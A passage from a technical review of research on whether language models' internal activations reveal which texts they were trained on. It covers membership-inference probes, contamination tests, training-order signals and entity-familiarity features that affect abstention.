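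Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues applied the same method to LLaVA-OneVision, a model that reads both images and text. Here the seen and unseen examples came from each dataset's own training, validation and test portions. The best AUCs ranged from 0.572 on a text-only dataset to 0.990 on ScienceQA, a set of illustrated science questions. They compared seen and unseen images using two measures of average similarity, found no relationship with the AUCs, and concluded that differences in content did not explain the results. But averages can miss such differences, as the translated captions in LAION-MI showed. With the same model, the method scored almost perfectly on one dataset and weakly on another, which could easily reflect how the datasets' creators divided the data.

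Tang and colleagues tried to remove the date problem by taking all their texts from one month. Their method, NA-PDD, looks at individual neurons in the model's MLPs and counts a neuron as active on a text if its output is above 1. Using 100 seen and 100 unseen reference texts, it picks out the neurons that are active at least 1.5 times as often on seen texts, and those with the opposite preference. A new text x then gets the score

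R(x) = (share of seen-preferring neurons active on x) / (share of unseen-preferring neurons active on x)

averaging each share over ten layers before dividing. A text that activates 30% of the first group and 20% of the second has a score of 1.5, and higher scores count as evidence that the model trained on the text.

On the date-split sets, the AUC was 0.572 to 0.593 for ArxivMIA and 0.716 to 0.758 for WikiMIA. On the new benchmark, CCNewsPDD, it was 0.921 to 0.997. All the articles in CCNewsPDD are from August 2017, but Tang and colleagues made the unseen ones by altering articles from the same collection. They translated the articles into French and back, replaced 15% of the tokens with another model's guesses, or had a model rephrase the text.

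Matching the dates this way introduced a new difference, because people wrote the seen texts and machines rewrote the unseen ones. A detector could reach 0.997 by recognising machine-rewritten prose. The original version of each unseen article was probably in the training data, so the model had most likely encountered the same facts and many of the same phrases. That should make these some of the hardest unseen texts to recognise, but the method did far better on them than on any natural text. The paper reports no text-only baseline, which would be especially informative here.

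### Newer methods and models

Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Breadcrumbs*, combine many internal measurements in a method called memTrace. One measurement is how far a token's vector moves from one layer to the next:

‖hₜ⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ − hₜ⁽ⁱ⁾‖

Other measurements cover how widely the model spreads its attention and how confident its predictions are. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then labels the text as seen or unseen. The paper reports an average AUC of 0.85 on what it calls popular benchmarks, and argues that earlier attacks did poorly because they used only the model's outputs. But popular benchmarks include date splits such as WikiMIA as well as same-corpus splits, so an average can't show whether the classifier still works when seen and unseen texts come from the same period. Some of the measurements also depend on text length. For example,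 the token position at which a quantity peaks tends to be higher in longer texts.

*AttenMIA* (2026) uses only attention patterns, on the hypothesis that attention is more concentrated when a model processes a text from its training data. Attention also depends on a text's wording and structure, so this method needs the same controls.

In *Was My Data Used for Training?*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models, including LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B. They reject using the cutoff date to separate seen from unseen texts. Instead, they collected text that first appeared after the models' cutoffs, fine-tuned the models on some of it, and counted the rest as unseen. Their method, NART, combines last-token activations from every layer and trains a network to place seen texts near one another and far from unseen ones. NART's AUC on Wikipedia text was about 0.98.

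If the included and excluded texts were otherwise alike, this is much stronger evidence that activations can reflect exposure than any result from a date split. But the paper is inconsistent about how the texts were split. Its introduction describes the fine-tuning design, while its problem statement defines texts from before a model's training as seen and later ones as unseen, and says the datasets are based on this distinction. Even with a clean split, a high score after fine-tuning might not carry over to pre-training data. Tan and colleagues ran separate tests on the pre-trained models Pythia-12B and DCLM-1B.

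Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, change a model's weights by one small step that makes an answer less likely, then measure how far the final-layer activation moves. They tested LLaMA-3.2 1B, GPT-Neo 2.7B and Gemma-3 4B. The seen examples were question-and-answer pairs that they had used for fine-tuning. The unseen examples contained either facts from after the model's training period or plausible wrong answers. Ranjan and colleagues consider these sets to have the same distribution, but a classifier could separate them by detecting new facts or false answers. The paper also contradicts itself, describing the movement for memorised examples as smaller in the abstract and stronger in the introduction.

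Nobody outside the developers can read activations from closed models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini, so *When Reasoning Leaks Membership* (2026) examines their written reasoning instead. It converts each reasoning trace into a sentence embedding and plots the embeddings with PCA. As the input texts become less familiar, the traces shift gradually from recall to inference. This shift may be a useful signal, but it doesn't show that the models' activations separate seen from unseen inputs.

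### Weighing the two explanations

Several findings fit both explanations. In LUMIA, larger models usually gave higher AUCs, but larger models both memorise more of their training data and represent dates and topics in more detail. In Liu and colleagues' test of transfer between subjects, using TinyLLaMA, a probe trained on scientific abstracts had an AUC of 0.732 on WikiMIA, almost as high as the 0.743 of a probe trained on Wikipedia text. The first probe can't have learned what old Wikipedia pages look like, so it must have used a more general signal, which could be the model's exposure to the page or its familiarity with the events the page describes. Transfer in the other direction, from Wikipedia text to scientific abstracts, was close to chance, with an AUC of 0.518.

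On date-split sets, LUMIA tended to do better with Pythia models trained on data that still contained duplicates. This offers some support for exposure as the explanation, because models should remember repeated text more strongly, while differences in date don't obviously explain the result. But Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues found no clear effect of duplicates on the same-corpus sets, where exposure should account for more of the signal.

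In Pythia, the layers where the probes did best suggest that they were picking up date and topic on the date-split sets. The best results on those sets came from around layers 3 to 5, where an average over tokens is still fairly close to a word count. On same-corpus sets, the best results came from around layer 10 and layers 15 to 18. In GPT-Neo, however, deeper layers were best on both kinds of set.

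The clearest evidence that the scores reflect date and topic is how much they fall when the sets are better matched. LUMIA's AUC on Wikipedia text was 0.93 with a date split and 0.57 with the lightly filtered same-corpus split. *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) reports that even strong attacks on pre-trained models stay below an AUC of 0.7 in practical settings, and that many of their decisions about individual texts are no more stable than a coin flip. This doesn't limit what activations could reveal, but it makes AUCs of 0.93 or 0.99 hard to attribute to exposure.

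The date-split results therefore show that activations separate older from newer text, but not whether exposure contributes to that separation. Liu and colleagues' probe gives the best reason to think it might, because its training labels were random, but the probe's advantage nearly disappeared on the deliberately contaminated model. Braun's null results, from experiments with known exposure, are another reason for caution.

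## Results where the training exposure is known

Two studies avoid the problem of dates because the people who trained the models controlled the training data. Their results seem to contradict each other. Braun's probes failed to separate benchmark questions that a model had trained on 50 times from similar questions it had never seen. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a model on invented names, and their probes distinguished names learned early from those learned late with over 90% accuracy.

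### Braun's test across layers

Braun wanted to detect whether a benchmark had leaked into a model's training data. Braun's protocol fits a ridge regression probe at every layer to separate suspect questions from unseen ones, using activations from before the answer. It is hard to know what accuracy the probe would reach if the model had trained on neither group, because even carefully matched questions may differ slightly in wording.

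One way to control for differences in wording is to train a classifier on the text alone and subtract its accuracy from the probe's. Braun tested this in simulations, using artificial activations for two groups that differed in wording but not in exposure. At the usual 5% significance level, a sound test should report contamination in about 5% of such cases. When the test used the largest difference at any layer, its false positive rate was 3% with 96 features in the text-only classifier, 53% with 400, and 98.8% with 1,200.

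This happened because the text-only classifier was given more features but no more examples. It became worse at finding the real difference between the groups, and its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570. Subtracting this lower accuracy from the probe's made the probe's advantage look larger. Realistic text-only classifiers often count short character sequences, which gives them far more features than an activation has dimensions, so this method would routinely find contamination in clean models. More generally, a text-only baseline with many features and few examples can score near chance on sets that do differ.

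Braun's solution is to test how the probe's accuracy changes with depth, instead of how high it is:

T = Σ w_ℓ A_ℓ, where Σ w_ℓ = 0

Here A_ℓ is the probe's balanced accuracy at layer ℓ. The weights w_ℓ rise from negative in the early layers to positive in the later ones, so T is positive if accuracy increases with depth. If three layers have accuracies of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60 and weights of −1, 0 and 1, then T is 0.08. Subtracting the same text-only accuracy from all three layers doesn't change T, so T doesn't depend on the size of the text-only classifier. Differences in wording are already present at the embedding layer, while any trace of memory has to come from later layers.

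However, differences in wording can also become easier or harder to decode at later layers. In a simulation where they became 50% stronger with depth, the false positive rate was 71.7%. In another, where they faded with depth, the test lost all ability to detect real exposure. Braun therefore estimates the expected pattern from unseen questions alone. A program splits them into two halves that differ in some surface feature, and looks for a split that the embedding layer separates about as well as it separates the real groups. It then fits the same probes to the two halves and subtracts their accuracy, B_ℓ:

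T_adj = Σ w_ℓ (A_ℓ − B_ℓ)

The model trained on neither half, so B_ℓ can reflect only differences between the texts. In the simulation with 71.7% false positives, this correction lowered the rate to 5%. The unseen set must be twice the size of the suspect set so that the baseline and the main comparison use equal numbers of questions. In one simulation, halving the baseline raised the false positive rate from 6.7% to 21.7%. The last step is a permutation test on the adjusted result.

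### Public models and planted questions

Braun first applied the protocol to Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. On WikiMIA, the text-only classifier was about 86% accurate, so the result is inconclusive under the protocol, even though the contrast across layers was nominally significant in both models. The other tests compared texts from the Pile's training and validation portions, with 500 seen texts per test. On GitHub code and Wikipedia articles, text-only accuracy was between 49% and 52%, and all four tests were null, with p-values of 0.94 or higher. These null results fit the weak results Duan and colleagues got on the Pile with other methods, and most of these texts appeared only about once in Pythia's training.

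To test heavier exposure, Braun used models that Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) had deliberately contaminated for *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. That team trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on Wikipedia text mixed with benchmark questions, including 1,000 chosen at random from the test file of PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks. They trained one model on 50 copies of these questions and another on 7. Because the 1,000 questions were chosen at random, the rest of the file provides comparable unseen questions. Liu and colleagues also used this team's models to get their near-chance results for benchmarks planted once or twice.

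Braun ran the test on both models, once with only the question (about seven words) and once with the full record (about 44 words). The last column of the table includes a further source of uncertainty, explained below.

| Copies | Text used | Text-only accuracy | Adjusted contrast | p-value | p-value with baseline noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.515 | +0.0035 | 0.210 | 0.312 |
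| 50 | Question only | 0.508 | +0.0049 | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.514 | +0.0108 | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.509 | −0.0046 | 0.909 | 0.803 |

Only one of the four tests was nominally significant, and there are good reasons to doubt it. It came from the model with 7 copies, although 50 copies should leave a stronger trace. In the same model, the test on the question alone pointed in the opposite direction. The contrast also became significant only after Braun subtracted the baseline.

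The baseline turned out to be very noisy. It depends on how the program happens to split the unseen questions, but the permutation test treats it as a fixed number. When Braun repeated the split with eight random seeds, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled-label results. To account for this, Braun added random noise to each shuffled result:

T̃ᵦ = Tᵦ + εᵦ, with εᵦ ~ N(0, σ²)

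Here b indexes the shuffles, and σ is the baseline's measured standard deviation. This raised the lowest p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, so none of the four tests detected contamination.

The model with 50 copies had nevertheless retained something from the file. Oren and colleagues compared the probability it gave to the planted questions in their original order with the probability it gave to shuffled orders. A model that never trained on the file should not systematically give the original order a higher probability. For PIQA, the p-value was too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. In general, their method became reliable at about four copies, and it missed all three benchmarks that they planted once in the main model. But a higher probability for the original order shows only that the model learned which questions follow one another. Braun's probe received each question on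 its own, so the order test doesn't guarantee that the probe had any trace to detect.

### What Braun's test could have missed

In simulations, Braun's test had about an 80% chance of detecting exposure that raised accuracy by one or two percentage points between the embedding layer and the best layer. The simulations assumed that the baseline split used a surface feature closely related to the real differences between questions. With a poorly chosen feature, the chance of detecting the same effect fell from 82.5% to 45%. On PIQA, the noisy baseline made the total uncertainty roughly 1.6 to 1.9 times what the original test assumed, so an effect would have to be that much larger to be equally detectable. However, the PIQA tests used 1,000 suspect questions instead of the simulations' 200, which makes small effects easier to detect. The real detection limit is therefore uncertain, and Braun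 has no way yet to convert it into a number of copies.

The test could also miss some large signals. It uses linear probes, so it can't detect a trace present only in some nonlinear combination of coordinates. The contrast across layers is designed for a signal that grows with depth, so its positive and negative weights would nearly cancel a trace that appeared at the first layer after the embeddings and stayed equally strong from then on.

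The correction may also have made the PIQA test worse overall. Because the training questions were chosen at random, a permutation test on ordinary held-out accuracy would be valid without a baseline. It would also be simpler and probably more sensitive.

### Six stages of invented names

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random strings such as "sjdhf", so that the model couldn't recognise anyone from its original training. They wrote four questions and answers about each person, such as "When was sjdhf born?" and "1st century BC". They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group at a time, going through each group's questions five times.

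Afterwards, Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model a question they had not used in fine-tuning, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and saved the activations before it answered. The invented names all had the same number of tokens, so length could not distinguish the groups. For each pair of groups, they trained a logistic regression probe on 80% of the names and tested it on the other 20%. The probe for the first and sixth groups was over 90% accurate. Groups from neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially if both came early. The probes worked best on activations from the end of the name and the end of the question, in the second half of the model's 16 layers.

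The controls support training order as the explanation. Probe accuracy was 50% when the labels were random, when the activations came from the original model, and when the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start. The probes did as well with 20 differently worded examples per person and a single pass as with four examples and five passes, so the effect doesn't depend on repeating the same sentences. A lighter method of fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave about 85% accuracy, and the effect also appeared in three small Qwen2.5 models.

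The paper's main plot shows the average activation for each group, and the six averages lie almost on a straight line in training order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues computed the horizontal axis by taking the difference between the stage 1 and stage 6 averages for each of four test questions in each of two fine-tuning runs, then averaging the eight resulting vectors. The vertical axis is the first principal component of the group averages after the horizontal component is removed, and it mainly keeps the different runs from overlapping.

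An axis made this way will place stages 1 and 6 far apart in the runs used to make it, but it won't necessarily put the four stages in between in the right order. The plot also includes two runs not used to make the axis. The stages fall in the correct order in both, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence because six groups can fall in 720 orders. An axis made only from stages 5 and 6 also put all the earlier stages in order, although axes made from stages 1 and 2 or stages 2 and 3 misplaced a few. The lines for different runs were roughly parallel, even though each run used different names. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction already existed in the model before they fine-tuned it.

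The plot of averages makes the groups look much more distinct than they are. Individual activations overlap heavily, and the information that distinguishes the groups is in directions with little variance. The two-dimensional plane that best fits the six averages captures only 1.13% of the variance of the individual activations. In a simpler experiment with two stages, the early and late groups overlapped completely in an ordinary PCA plot. The first principal component accounted for less than 7% of the variance, and the first ten together for less than 30%.

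### Unseen, old and recent names

The 90% accuracy is for telling apart two groups that the model had trained on, so it isn't a direct test of whether activations separate seen from unseen inputs. The closest evidence comes from copies of the model saved after each training stage. In these copies, the average for the latest group was at one end of the axis, the averages for groups the model had not yet trained on were at the other end, and those for groups from earlier stages were in between.

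After the fourth stage, however, the first group had moved back so far that its average was indistinguishable from those of unseen groups. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then made a second axis from the difference between unseen and previously learned groups. This axis separated them at every stage and arranged the learned groups in training order. These results are for group averages, and the paper doesn't report how accurately a probe could classify a single name as seen or unseen.

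A name's position on the first axis depends mostly on when the model last trained on it, not on when it first did. When the researchers trained the model on one of the earlier groups again in a seventh stage, that group's average position moved to the recent end. Sometimes the groups that had originally followed it moved with it, and their order reversed. The amount of training also matters. Training on one group for 15 passes instead of five moved it further towards the recent end.

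Recency doesn't explain everything, though. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups mixed together, which made every group equally recent. The averages moved closer together but kept their original order. Probes could still separate the first and sixth groups with about 63% accuracy, and with about 60% in a version that used more natural names such as "prickly cyan mouse". Most of the decline came in the first few passes, and accuracy then stayed fairly level.

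Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model to state whether it had learned a name in the first or second of two training stages. It was right for 79.8% of the names not used in this fine-tuning. The researchers don't claim that models normally use this information.

### Activation size, confidence and loss

Training on a name could simply make its activations larger or the model more confident. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested both possibilities in the two-stage experiment. At the last token, activations for recent names were about 4.5% larger on average. But at another token, where the two groups' activations were the same size on average, a probe was still about 70% accurate.

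They also balanced the probe's training data on six statistics of each activation: its overall size, its largest value, and the mean, spread, skew and kurtosis of its coordinates. They divided each statistic into bins and kept equal numbers of early and late examples for every combination of bins. Balancing discards data, so they compared the resulting probes with ones trained on random subsets of the same size. Balancing reduced accuracy more than random removal did at only two or three of the last ten tokens.

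To control for the model's confidence, they balanced the examples on seven statistics of its next-token scores, including the highest score and the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. This reduced accuracy at only two of the last ten tokens, but the drop there was larger. They also had the model write 20 continuations from each token and balanced the examples on how uncertain and varied these were. That reduced accuracy by several percentage points at most tokens, but left it well above chance.

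Krasheninnikov and colleagues also conclude that loss, the model's prediction error, doesn't explain the result, but their evidence for this is less direct. The controls they describe use the probabilities of earlier tokens in the test question and don't match names on how well the model had learned the original questions about them. A probe could therefore still be detecting how well the model knows each name. The researchers themselves suggest that training order and the difference between known and unknown entities might both reflect some notion of confidence.

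### Why both results could be right

Noise in Braun's test can't explain the whole difference. A signal as strong as the one for invented names would put accuracy about 40 points above chance, far above any plausible detection limit. Any trace of the planted PIQA questions that grew with depth must have been much weaker than that signal.

An invented name is a distinctive string that the model has linked to several facts, and the activation at the end of the name can draw on all of them. A PIQA question consists of ordinary words that the model has seen in many other places. An experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues shows how much this difference matters. They used every name in both training stages, but with different questions in each, and tested whether a probe could identify the stage in which the model had trained on a particular question. Accuracy was only about 60%, so even recent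 fine-tuning left only a weak trace of individual questions, and the signal disappeared completely after 30 passes of mixed training.

The end of a name is an obvious place to look for what a model has learned about it. A question or passage has no equally obvious place. What the model remembers might show up most clearly in the middle, where a distinctive phrase begins, but Braun kept only the last token of each text.

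**Recent and older training.** The model had just finished fine-tuning on the names alone. The PIQA questions were a tiny part of pretraining. In the model with 50 copies of PIQA, all the planted benchmarks together made up about 20 million of 20.2 billion tokens.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured how timing affects memorisation by inserting texts into only part of a model's pretraining. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of pretraining. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they appeared throughout. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that even 12 repetitions of a benchmark question can stop affecting accuracy significantly after enough further training. The effect lasts longer with more repetitions. In *Train Once,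 Answer All* (2025), 144 repetitions still had a significant effect after further training on about 100 tokens per model parameter.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* also concludes that new data is important for forgetting. The mixed training on invented names repeated the same names and added no new data. The 63% accuracy that remained therefore doesn't show that the signal would survive months of pretraining on other text.

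How detectable a text is depends on more than how recently the model trained on it. When Shi and colleagues compared three stages of training, the best method that used output probabilities had an average AUC of 0.59 for the first stage, 0.78 for the middle stage and 0.67 for the last. They attribute the pattern to the type of data, because curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other texts.

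The number of repetitions doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. Each invented name appeared in about 20 training examples, while one of the PIQA models was trained on each planted question 50 times. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that 50 copies should leave a clear trace. They inserted texts at random into the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The table shows the AUC of a simple attack that uses prediction error to tell the inserted texts from similar ones they left out.

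| Copies in training | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The attack was barely better than guessing with one copy, which is consistent with Braun's null results on the Pile, but almost perfect with 64 copies. The null result on PIQA at 50 copies is therefore surprising. The PIQA model was smaller, and smaller models memorise less, but its training data was also about 25 times smaller, and Wei and colleagues found that models memorise a repeated text better when there is less other data. Running the same attack on individual PIQA questions would help explain the result. If the attack separated planted from unseen questions, the model had memorised the planted ones and Braun's probe failed to detect this. If the attack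 also failed, the model probably memorised little about each question.

**Memorised and merely seen texts.** Other probes do well on texts that a model can recite. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a probe on several memorised passages, such as software licences, and tested it on another memorised passage that it had not seen. For comparison, they wrote paraphrases that the model couldn't recite. A probe can also separate two sets of paraphrases by their wording, so they subtracted its accuracy on that task:

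gap = accuracy(memorised vs paraphrase) − accuracy(paraphrase vs paraphrase)

The average gap was between 0.19 and 0.35 in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B. In a larger test on Pythia-70M with 30 memorised documents from the Pile, the probe reached 96.5% accuracy at its best layer, with a gap of 0.413. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) also separates memorised from non-memorised sequences, with an AUC of up to 0.929 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.811 in Qwen3-0.6B.

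These results suggest that strongly memorised texts share something in a model's activations, but they don't compare seen with unseen text. In Rupa and Andy's larger test, the comparison documents also came from the Pile. The groups differed in how well the model could reproduce them, with 98% of tokens correct for the memorised documents and 35% for the others. All but two of the memorised documents came from GitHub, where standard boilerplate is common. Wording also accounts for part of the gap. A network with random weights, which can't have memorised anything, had an average gap of 0.188 on the smaller set of passages, compared with 0.323 for the trained model.

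The Hubble models could help separate these explanations. Their training data includes biographies and ordinary book passages, inserted at random between 0 and 256 times, and for some of the models the inserted texts appear only early or only late in training. Fitting the same kind of probe at the end of a person's name and at the end of a passage would show whether the strong result for invented names depends on names, on recent training or on both.

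## Whether the model uses the signal

A probe can detect information that doesn't affect the model's output, so researchers test whether the model uses the signal by changing its activations as it runs and checking whether its answers change. Most of this work compares known with unknown entities rather than seen with unseen inputs. The researchers look for changes in abstention, which means declining to answer for lack of information, not because a request is harmful.

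### How an intervention works

Let h be an activation and v a direction of length 1. Steering adds some amount α of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

Removal subtracts whatever part of h lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Suppose v represents an unfamiliar name and affects whether the model answers. Adding v should make the model decline questions about famous people, and removing it should make the model answer questions about unfamiliar people. Any large change can disrupt a model, so researchers also steer with random directions of the same strength for comparison.

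Even with that control, steering can mislead if α is too large. If α is twice the length of h, and v is perpendicular to h, the added part makes up 80% of the new vector's squared length. Later layers then receive an input that the model would never produce itself, and their response may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore distinguish control from use. Steering can show that a direction controls a behaviour, but researchers need to test values that occur on ordinary inputs to show that the model uses the direction.

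### Finding features for known and unknown entities

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Ferrando and colleagues, who looked for directions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ

Here b is a constant vector, dⱼ is a direction in the dictionary and aⱼ is its strength for this activation. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many directions at once, so most strengths are zero for any given token. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses an autoencoder that describes each activation of one small model with 50 of 32,768 directions. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as expressions of politeness. The autoencoder never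 receives the labels "known" and "unknown", so it can't create a feature just to fit them. But with so many features, some will match the labels by chance, so researchers need to test the ones they choose on new entities.

Ferrando and colleagues started with nearly 35,000 players, films, cities and songs and kept those that counted as clearly known or unknown, judged by how many facts the model recalled. They ran published autoencoders for Gemma 2 on these entities. At the last token of each name, they checked which features were active, meaning that their strength was above zero. The separation score for an unknown-entity feature is

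s = (share of unknown entities on which it is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active)

For example, a feature that is active on 70% of unknown films and 10% of known ones has a score of 0.6 for films. The score for a known-entity feature reverses the subtraction. To find a feature that works for all four types of entity, they chose the one whose lowest score across those types was highest. They excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

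In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 of 26, then levelled off, and the most general features were in the middle layers. The chosen known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". When Che and Li tested these two features on 800 held-out entities, the known-entity feature had an AUC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity feature had one of 0.745.

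The 283 songs released after the cutoff are the closest this experiment comes to a test on unseen inputs. The table shows how often each feature was active on their titles.

| Feature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity | 76% | 55% | 53% |
| Known-entity | 13.4% | 22% | 6% |

The pattern is in the expected direction, but in both Gemma models the unknown-entity feature was inactive on nearly half the titles. A new song can have a familiar title, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of the songs may have been in the training data.

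### Steering and removing the features

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect abstention in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines questions about unknown entities. They steered at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn. Adding the unknown-entity feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four types of entity. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. For comparison, they steered with ten random features.

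The researchers then edited the model's weights so that no layer could write anything along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than steering that the model uses the direction, because the edit adds nothing artificial to the activations. However, the paper reports random controls only for steering, so some of the drop could come from the damage that any such edit does.

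Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it could lead the model to invent an answer, such as one about Wilson Brown, the nonexistent basketball player.

The steering strengths in these experiments were 400 to 550, about twice the length of the activations. The result is sensitive to this choice. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the model answered Berlin without steering. At a strength of 200 it replied that it lacked access to the information, but at 500 it called Barnhorst a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 its reply began with a fragment of a word.

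Ferrando and colleagues also looked at how the features might affect recall. In the later layers, some attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention part) move facts from an entity's name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head promotes words like "NBA" and "Clippers". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to the name, even for a known entity, and adding the known-entity feature increased it. These features may therefore affect whether the model retrieves facts as well as whether it declines to answer.

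The results were weaker in larger models. Steering changed refusals less in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the 2B model, and in Llama the known-entity feature didn't reduce refusals. In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-entity feature reduced attention to the name significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, although the second-best feature did so in nine.

### Known, common or easy to guess

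The known and unknown labels reflect what the model can recall rather than what it saw in training, so a player who appeared several times in the training data can still be labeled unknown. The labels are also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because a model can guess some attributes, perhaps a city's country from the sound of its name, and can have information about an entity but not the particular facts in the test. Ferrando and colleagues accept both kinds of error because they needed only a reasonable separation between the groups.

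It is harder to rule out that the features respond to how common a name is. Models usually know more about entities that appear often in their training data, so a feature that responds to common names would look like one that detects knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues tested a related possibility, that the features only track how predictable each token is. On ordinary web text, the correlation between a feature's activation and the token's probability was at most 0.067. But most of the features were active on less than 1% of tokens, so the correlation across all tokens would be small even if they responded mainly to rare names. The unknown-entity features did tend to be active on less probable tokens.

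Che and Li avoided part of this problem by using two names for the same entity, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, the more common name increased the known-entity feature and made the model's answers 11.2 percentage points more accurate, so the feature depends partly on the name. Copying the entire activation from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of the gain in accuracy, but copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The information that helps the model recall facts about the entity is therefore elsewhere in the activation.

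Fine-tuning a model on invented names, some with facts attached and some without, would separate familiarity with a name from knowledge about its owner. Researchers could also test directly whether exposure affects abstention by steering the model along the axis between unseen and learned names that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found while studying training order.

### Changes within the normal range

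Che and Li first confirmed the published steering result. On 400 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity feature at a strength of 400 raised abstention in Gemma 2 2B from 33% to 79%. They then set the feature's value at only the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its normal range changed abstention by only 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to the much higher value reached in the published steering raised abstention by 12 points. The increase in the first test was larger, at 46 points, partly because that steering also covered the tokens after the name.

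Their next test used matched pairs of questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Gemma abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown ones. To measure how much of this gap a feature can produce, they copied its value from the unknown question into the known one, and they call this measure installation. To measure how much of the gap disappears without the feature's usual value, they copied in the other direction, and they call this removal. A score of 1 would mean the feature accounts for the whole gap.

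They ran the same test on the difference-of-means axis between known and unknown entities, in case the autoencoder had split a useful signal into pieces. To check that the method can detect signals a model does use, they also tested 147 features that a small Pythia model uses to match verbs to their subjects.

| What they copied | Model | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
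| Known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Known/unknown axis | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Known/unknown axis | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Verb agreement features | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For the unknown-entity feature, an installation score of 0.12 corresponds to a change of about 3.4 points in the abstention rate. None of the four results for the published features was clearly different from zero, but with only 148 pairs, the test could have missed a modest effect.

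The axes did better, but the results differed by model. In Llama, giving known entities an unknown entity's value on the axis made the model abstain almost as often as it does on unknown entities, but removing that value from unknown entities barely reduced abstention. Llama may carry the same information in several places, so that changing one makes little difference. In Gemma, removing the value had a larger effect than adding it, which suggests that abstention depends on the axis but also needs something else.

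These results undermine the inference that a model normally uses a direction if strong steering along it changes the model's behavior. They don't refute what Ferrando and colleagues found with their weight edit, because that edit blocked the direction throughout the model, while Che and Li changed it at one token and layer. A change at a single point can have a much smaller effect. When Che and Li removed a direction for refusing instructions at one point, refusals fell by about 5 points, compared with 45 when they removed it everywhere.

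Other direct tests have also had mixed results. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the direction that perfectly separated fake entities from real ones made refusal words less likely. Removing it hardly changed the model's prediction for the capital of an invented country, Norlandia. Che and Li also cite Vicentino's attempt to replicate the entity-feature results in Qwen, where steering a single feature didn't improve calibration and removing several increased hallucination.

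### Answering or declining by default

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers proposed a more detailed mechanism after tracing how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku contribute to later features and to the output. In that model, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the model recognises an entity and has an answer, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies.

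The model declined to name the sport played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, but answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. They also found an error that fits this mechanism and occurred without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. The familiar name seems to have led the model to answer even though it lacked the fact it needed.

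The interventions supported most, but not all, of this account. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Interesting effects also required intervention strengths well above the features' normal values, so Che and Li's objection applies here too.

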